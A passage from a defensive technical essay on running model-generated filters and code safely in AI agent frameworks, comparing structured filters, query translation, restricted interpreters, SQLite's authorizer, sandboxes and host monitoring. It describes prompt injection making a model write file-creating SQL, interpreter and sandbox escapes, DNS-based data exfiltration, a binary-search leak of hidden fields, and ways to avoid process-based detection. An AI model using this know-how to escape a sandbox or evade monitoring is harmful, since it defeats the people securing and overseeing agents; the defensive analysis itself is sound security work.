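def matches(hotel, field, op, value):
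    if type(value) is not FIELDS[field]:
        raise TypeError("wrong type of value for this field")
    return OPERATORS[op](getattr(hotel, field), value)

found = [h for h in hotels if matches(h, "city", "==", "Paris")]
```

The Hotel class declares a record's fields, such as name and city as text and price as a whole number. The first line collects those names and types. An unlisted field or operator, or a value of the wrong type, causes an error. In the hotel finder, the developer would set the field to "city" and the operator to "==" and let the model supply only the value.

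Python never parses the value, so a search for L'Aquila works without escaping, and an injected "or True" is just part of the city's name. The model's text is only used as one side of a comparison, so the libraries the application has loaded make no difference. This argument assumes that records hold plain values.

Longer conditions fit the same scheme. neo4j-haystack, a package that connects the Haystack framework to the Neo4j graph database, accepts nested dictionaries such as this one:

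```
{"operator": "AND", "conditions": [
    {"field": "city", "operator": "==", "value": "Paris"},
    {"field": "price", "operator": "<=", "value": 200}]}
```

The package's parser turns the dictionary into a small tree and raises an error if an operator is unknown or a value is missing. A tree also protects access rights better than a text filter, where a stray "or True" can cancel the condition on the record's owner. The framework can join the owner condition and the model's filter under one AND, so an OR inside the model's filter has no effect on the owner condition.

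If the model chooses the field, a filter can still reveal values the user shouldn't see. Suppose each record includes the lowest price the hotel would accept, a whole number from 1 to 1,000 that the agent never displays. An attacker can filter on it with "<=", check whether the hotel still appears, and halve the range with every search. Ten searches are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The list of allowed fields, FIELDS in the example above, should therefore contain only those the user may read.

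The developer gives up any filter that the operators don't cover. A search for three nights under 400 euros needs arithmetic, so either the calling code divides 400 by three first or the developer adds an operator for it. Case-insensitive matching needs another operator. Adding operators is tedious, but each one is a short function that somebody wrote expecting values from outside the program.

### Translating the filter into a query

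When a vector store has its own database engine, the framework doesn't have to evaluate the filter itself. It can parse the filter into a syntax tree and translate the tree into the database's query language. Semantic Kernel's other vector stores work this way, so they didn't have the flaw in its in-memory collection.

Microsoft's vector-data library for .NET does this for filters that developers write as C# lambdas. The compiler turns each lambda into an expression tree, so the library has no text to parse. *FilterTranslatorBase.cs*, which the library's database connectors share, matches the tree against known patterns. It accepts a field only if the filter reads it directly from the record and the collection's schema contains its name. It also rejects filters that convert a field to an unrelated type.

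When a filter compares a field with a variable, the library reads the variable and, if the database supports it, sends the value separately as a parameter. In SQL the Paris search would become:

`SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = ?`

The database receives the city alongside the query and never parses it as SQL. Some databases don't accept parameters, so the library places the value in the tree as a constant, and the connector must quote it by that database's rules when writing it into the query text. A framework can't use Python's repr() for this, because SQL doubles an apostrophe inside a string, as in `'L''Aquila'`, whereas Python puts a backslash before it.

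Field names need separate handling because a placeholder can only stand for a value, so the name has to appear in the query itself. The .NET library's schema check covers them, but the neo4j-haystack parser requires only that a field name is present, so the component that writes the database query has to check or quote the name. Spring AI's store failed at this step by leaving a filter's key unescaped.

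Translation also limits developers to filters that both the translator and the database support. To translate a test of whether a list contains a value, the .NET code recognises three different methods named Contains(). It needed the third because C# 14 began to choose a different method for the same line of source code. A translator that has not been updated for such a change rejects legitimate filters, which is inconvenient but safe.

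The .NET code has one exception. If a filter constructs a date from something other than constants, such as a time-zone offset that a function computes, the library tries to compile and run that part of the filter. This is harmless while a developer writes the lambda in source code. An application that built such expression trees from a model's output would have to check the date expressions first, or it would reintroduce limited code evaluation.

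### Interpreters for a restricted language

An agent that answers open questions needs to run more than comparisons. Agents built with Hugging Face's smolagents framework act by writing Python, which the framework runs in its own interpreter. According to the *smolagents documentation*, the interpreter parses the code into a syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time. It permits only imports on a list, caps the number of operations and refuses any operation its developers haven't defined. Hugging Face reported using the interpreter widely without ever seeing damage to the environment, but also called it "not watertight".

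Two reported escapes justify that caution. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes one from version 1.14.0 through modules on the permitted list, the same weakness that HiddenLayer found when LlamaIndex permitted all of pandas. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes another, through double-underscore attributes that the interpreter didn't check fully. The interpreter replaces Python's evaluator but still works on ordinary Python objects, which link to the rest of the program, so it has to block each dangerous link itself.

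Developers can also weaken the interpreter by allowing more imports. The security company NCC Group advises against this. It recommends limiting generated code to logic, mathematics, text handling and tool calls, and writing a narrow tool for each service the agent needs.

Monty, from the company Pydantic, is a Python interpreter written in Rust, with its own objects and no way to call native code. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a program in Monty can't open a file or start a process unless the host provides a means, because the interpreter contains no such operation. A blocklist has to keep expressions from reaching eval(), but Monty makes it available. An attacker gains nothing by reaching it there, since the code it runs faces the same limits as the code that called it.

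The host can pass in its own functions and objects. For each object, the developer lists the attributes and methods that the program may use, and both lists start empty. A method that returns another object causes an error unless the developer has specified how to expose that object too. This addresses the mistake behind simpleeval's 2026 flaw, where an expression could reach a module through an object the application had supplied.

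Pydantic has paid people to attack Monty. Someone won the first round in under 48 hours with a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Rust normally prevents such bugs except in sections marked as unsafe, and Pydantic acknowledges using a few of those. The first round drew one and a half million requests, and afterward Pydantic said it was "not claiming Monty is now bug-free". Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reported in August that nobody escaped in the second round, which started at the end of May 2026.

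This absence of reports is stronger evidence than a missing CVE usually is, because people could earn money by breaking Monty. Even so, Monty is a young project. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the page for an August release, still called it experimental and "not ready for prime time", although some companies already used it in production.

Monty originally ran inside the agent's own process. Prefect, which co-sponsored the second round, pointed out that an escape would compromise the host. Monty now runs in a separate worker process that starts without the host's environment variables, where applications often keep passwords. A crash or memory error now stops only the worker. But the worker doesn't run in a container or virtual machine, so code that escaped the interpreter could still act on the machine with the permissions of the worker's account. Pydantic recommends a remote server for stronger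 protection.

By default, a local Monty worker has no overall deadline, and Pydantic advises setting one along with a limit on execution time. Each worker also serves up to 1,000 sessions by default before Monty replaces it, so a compromised worker could expose other users' data. Pydantic suggests replacing the worker after every session if users don't trust each other.

Sandboxes for other languages have a mixed record. GitLab researchers used AI tools to find an escape from vm2, a library for running untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js program. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* traces the flaw to a configuration given as an example in vm2's instructions. Version 3.11.7 blocks the reported attack, but GitLab recommends containers or separate processes for truly untrusted code.

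The spreadsheet program Grist is a closer parallel to filters, because the attacker only has to write a formula. Grist ran its users' Python formulas in Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, a format that normally confines programs to their own memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pyodide Sandbox Escape Enables Remote Code Execution in Grist-Core* reports that one malicious formula could run commands on the server. Grist's developers kept Pyodide but ran it inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime that controls access with permissions. Underhill (2026) reported at *DEF CON 34* that Pyodide sandbox flaws affected seven products.

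### Refusing the action at the database

If a model writes a whole database query, parameters don't help much because the framework has no fixed template to fill and the model also controls the text around the parameters. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a 2026 survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, recommends read-only execution and output checks in addition to parameters. Read-only execution blocks writes at the point where the query runs.

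LlamaIndex's developers chose this approach for JSONalyzeQueryEngine, a component that loads JSON data into a SQLite database and asks a model to write SQL for it. NVD's *CVE-2024-12911 Detail* reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write SQL that creates arbitrary files or makes the service unavailable. The SQL can create files because SQLite's command for attaching a second database to a connection creates the database file if it doesn't exist.

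Instead of searching the query for forbidden keywords, as the repair agent tested by Ma and colleagues did, LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application supplies and that SQLite calls while it compiles a statement. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* explains that the function receives a code for each action the statement would take and can allow it, ignore it or reject the whole statement. A strict version in Python is short:

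```
ALLOWED = {sqlite3.SQLITE_SELECT, sqlite3.SQLITE_READ}

def authorize(action, *details):
    return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK if action in ALLOWED else sqlite3.SQLITE_DENY

connection.set_authorizer(authorize)
```

With this function in place, a query can read a column named "attach", because the function permits reading any column. A command that attaches a database fails before it runs, however the attacker spells it. The function also rejects useful calculations such as an average price, because SQLite treats them as function calls, so a developer would have to permit some functions by name.

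The authorizer can hide a field by ignoring reads of it. SQLite then substitutes an empty value (NULL) for the column. An attacker who tries to guess a hotel's lowest acceptable price by filtering on it learns nothing, because every comparison is against NULL.

The authorizer doesn't stop a permitted query from running for a long time or reading a whole table. SQLite's developers advise lowering SQLite's resource limits as well. The authorizer is off by default, and each connection can have only one, so a library that installs its own replaces the application's. SQLite may also recompile a statement during execution if the structure of the database has changed, so the authorizer has to stay in place until the query finishes.

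The advisories list different fixed versions. NVD gives 0.5.1, while GitLab's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025) gives 0.12.3 of the main llama-index package. NVD's number probably refers to llama-index-experimental, because a LlamaIndex release note lists the engine under version 0.5.2 of that package. The engine is therefore in the package whose flaws LlamaIndex no longer treats as vulnerabilities.

Python has no equivalent of SQLite's authorizer that would make eval() safe. It has audit hooks, which are functions that the interpreter calls when a program opens a file or imports a module, but the manual advises against building a sandbox on them because malicious code can easily disable or bypass a hook added from Python. SQLite's authorizer works because a SQL statement can't access the memory of the program that checks it.

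### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Isolation limits what hostile code can reach if it runs. How much it protects depends on what the developer isolates. If the whole agent runs in a container, an attacker who takes over its process still gets the agent's passwords and database connections, because they are in the container too. If only the evaluator runs in a separate container with no passwords and no network, the attacker gets the hotel records that the filter was examining. The attacker could also falsify the results, so the agent has to treat them as untrusted.

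Speed is one reason developers don't isolate every expression. Pydantic's *Monty* gives startup times of 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, 1.5 seconds for a new environment from a sandboxing service, and less than a millisecond for Monty. The comparison favors Monty because Monty takes a worker from a pool that is already running, while the others start from scratch. A framework could avoid most of the delay by keeping a container running for filters.

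A sandbox's boundary includes every function that moves data across it. In Semantic Kernel's CVE-2026-25592, an attacker could write files to the host through a download helper that a developer had exposed by mistake, although the cloud sandbox's own isolation did not fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) classifies the flaw as path traversal, an old weakness in which outsiders control where a program reads or writes files, and rates its severity 9.9.

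The unrestricted upload helper created a risk in the other direction. According to Microsoft, a prompt injection could have used it to copy login keys into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read them. This affected both the Python and .NET versions, which may explain why GitLab lists the Python package as vulnerable before 1.39.3 even though the advisory's title mentions only .NET. Python version 1.39.4, which fixed the in-memory filter, is past both thresholds, but users still have to turn on the upload protections.

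Pydantic makes the same distinction for Monty. It guarantees that a program can reach only what the host gives it, but "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe". A host function that reads any path it receives would give the program access to every file the host can read, so reviewers should treat the arguments to each host function as input from an attacker.

Network access is another common gap. In March, The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reported that the security company BeyondTrust had found such a gap in Amazon's code interpreter for agents. Amazon had promised that the interpreter's sandbox mode allowed no network access, but code running in it could still look up domain names. An attacker who controls a domain can hide data in the names the code looks up and return commands in the answers. Amazon considered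 this intended behaviour and told customers who need full isolation to use its private-network mode.

The damage also depended on the rights the customer had given the interpreter. If its role could read company storage, an attacker could send that data out through the lookups, but otherwise there would have been little to steal. Developers should therefore give a sandbox few rights even when they trust its isolation.

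Developers can test a sandbox by running code inside it. *SandboxEval*, which Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues published in 2025, is a set of 51 small programs that attempt things a sandbox should prevent, such as listing environment variables, changing files or contacting other machines. One makes a domain-name lookup, so it would probably have revealed the gap in Amazon's sandbox mode. Rabin and colleagues ran the programs in an open-source system for testing AI models. The system mostly behaved as intended, but it exposed environment variables that the team decided to investigate. Such tests find configuration mistakes, which are common and easy to fix, but they can't find unknown flaws in the sandbox itself.

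Virtual machines isolate code more strongly than containers because each virtual machine has its own operating system kernel. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes how the cloud company Vercel runs code from agents and customers. The code runs in a container inside a small virtual machine, and a firewall outside the machine checks every connection. The firewall can also add passwords to outgoing requests, so the code can use a service without having access to the password.

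Vercel offered a million dollars in bounties for breaking this design. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that in early October a researcher found a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs the virtual machines, and that Vercel's chief executive confirmed it. The researcher described a full escape to the host, but Vercel had not yet published technical details. So even the strongest common form of isolation can fail, although finding such a flaw takes far more skill than finding a name that a blocklist omits.

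### Watching the host

Because any of these barriers can fail, defenders also need to watch the host, as Microsoft advises. Its sample searches list about twenty programs that an attacker might start from the agent's process, including command shells, download tools and utilities that reveal who is logged in.

These searches work best for an agent that has no reason to start programs. A hotel finder that opens a command shell is almost certainly compromised, so a single event justifies an alert. An agent that routinely runs code produces the same events during normal work. Moving that work into a sandbox makes the host's log useful for detection again, but operators then have to collect the sandbox's logs too.

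An attacker could also avoid starting any new program. Code inside the agent's process can read its memory and use its open database connections, so a search for new processes would find nothing. Unusual outbound connections could still reveal the attack, since a hotel finder normally contacts only a few services. If the agent itself runs in a virtual machine like Vercel's, a firewall outside the machine keeps recording connections even after an attacker takes over the agent.

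### Comparing the designs

The consequences of a mistake differ more than the likelihood of one, and they are also easier to establish.

| Design | What a filter can express | What the developer has to get right | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured filter | Comparisons joined by AND, OR and NOT | The lists of fields and operators | The search returns or reveals too many records |
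| Translation to a query | Whatever the translator and the database both support | Quoting of values and field names | The attacker changes the database query |
| Restricted interpreter | Much of Python | The interpreter, and every object passed to it | Code runs with the interpreter's rights |
| Enforcement at the database | Most queries that only read data | The list of permitted actions, and resource limits | The query takes an unwanted action in the database |
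| Isolation | Anything | Rights, network access and helper functions | Code reaches the host or other services |
| eval() behind a check | Whatever Python the check accepts | Every rule in the check | Code runs with the agent's rights |

Developers can combine these designs. An agent might use structured filters for searches and an isolated interpreter for questions about tables, which require calculation. For code that already depends on eval(), it is also reasonable to check each expression and then evaluate it in a container with few privileges.

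### The case for keeping a checked evaluator

Microsoft kept eval() in Semantic Kernel's in-memory store and fixed the vulnerability by adding four checks that run before it. This lets users upgrade without rewriting their agents. A new filter format would have broken existing applications, and some teams would have postponed the upgrade and stayed vulnerable.

Developers also want full expressions, because a fixed list of operators won't cover a condition such as a price per bed below a limit that depends on the season. A developer working in a source file can write that condition as a function, which the framework can call directly without eval(). Text filters are needed only when the condition comes from somewhere else, such as a settings file, a user or a model, and that is when allowing full Python is most dangerous.

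The other argument for eval() is that an in-memory store has no query engine to translate filters for. SQLite weakens this argument because it comes with most Python installations and can keep a database in memory, as it does in LlamaIndex's JSON engine. The framework could copy the fields that filters use into a SQLite table and pass the city as a parameter. This would use some memory, and fields that hold lists, such as a hotel's tags, would need a second table. A short interpreter that walks the filter's syntax tree would avoid the copying.

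eval() does have an advantage in speed, since Python compiles the filter once and then runs it on each record. A tree interpreter written in Python would be slower on a large collection. It can recover much of the difference by converting the tree into nested functions once, before the search starts, and for a store of a few thousand hotels the delay would hardly be noticeable next to the model's response time.

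Compatibility is therefore the best reason to keep the evaluator, and it applies only to applications that already supply filters as text. Semantic Kernel's default search function doesn't need the evaluator because it generates only equality tests. Microsoft could handle those tests with a comparison like the one above and use eval() only for developers who ask for it.
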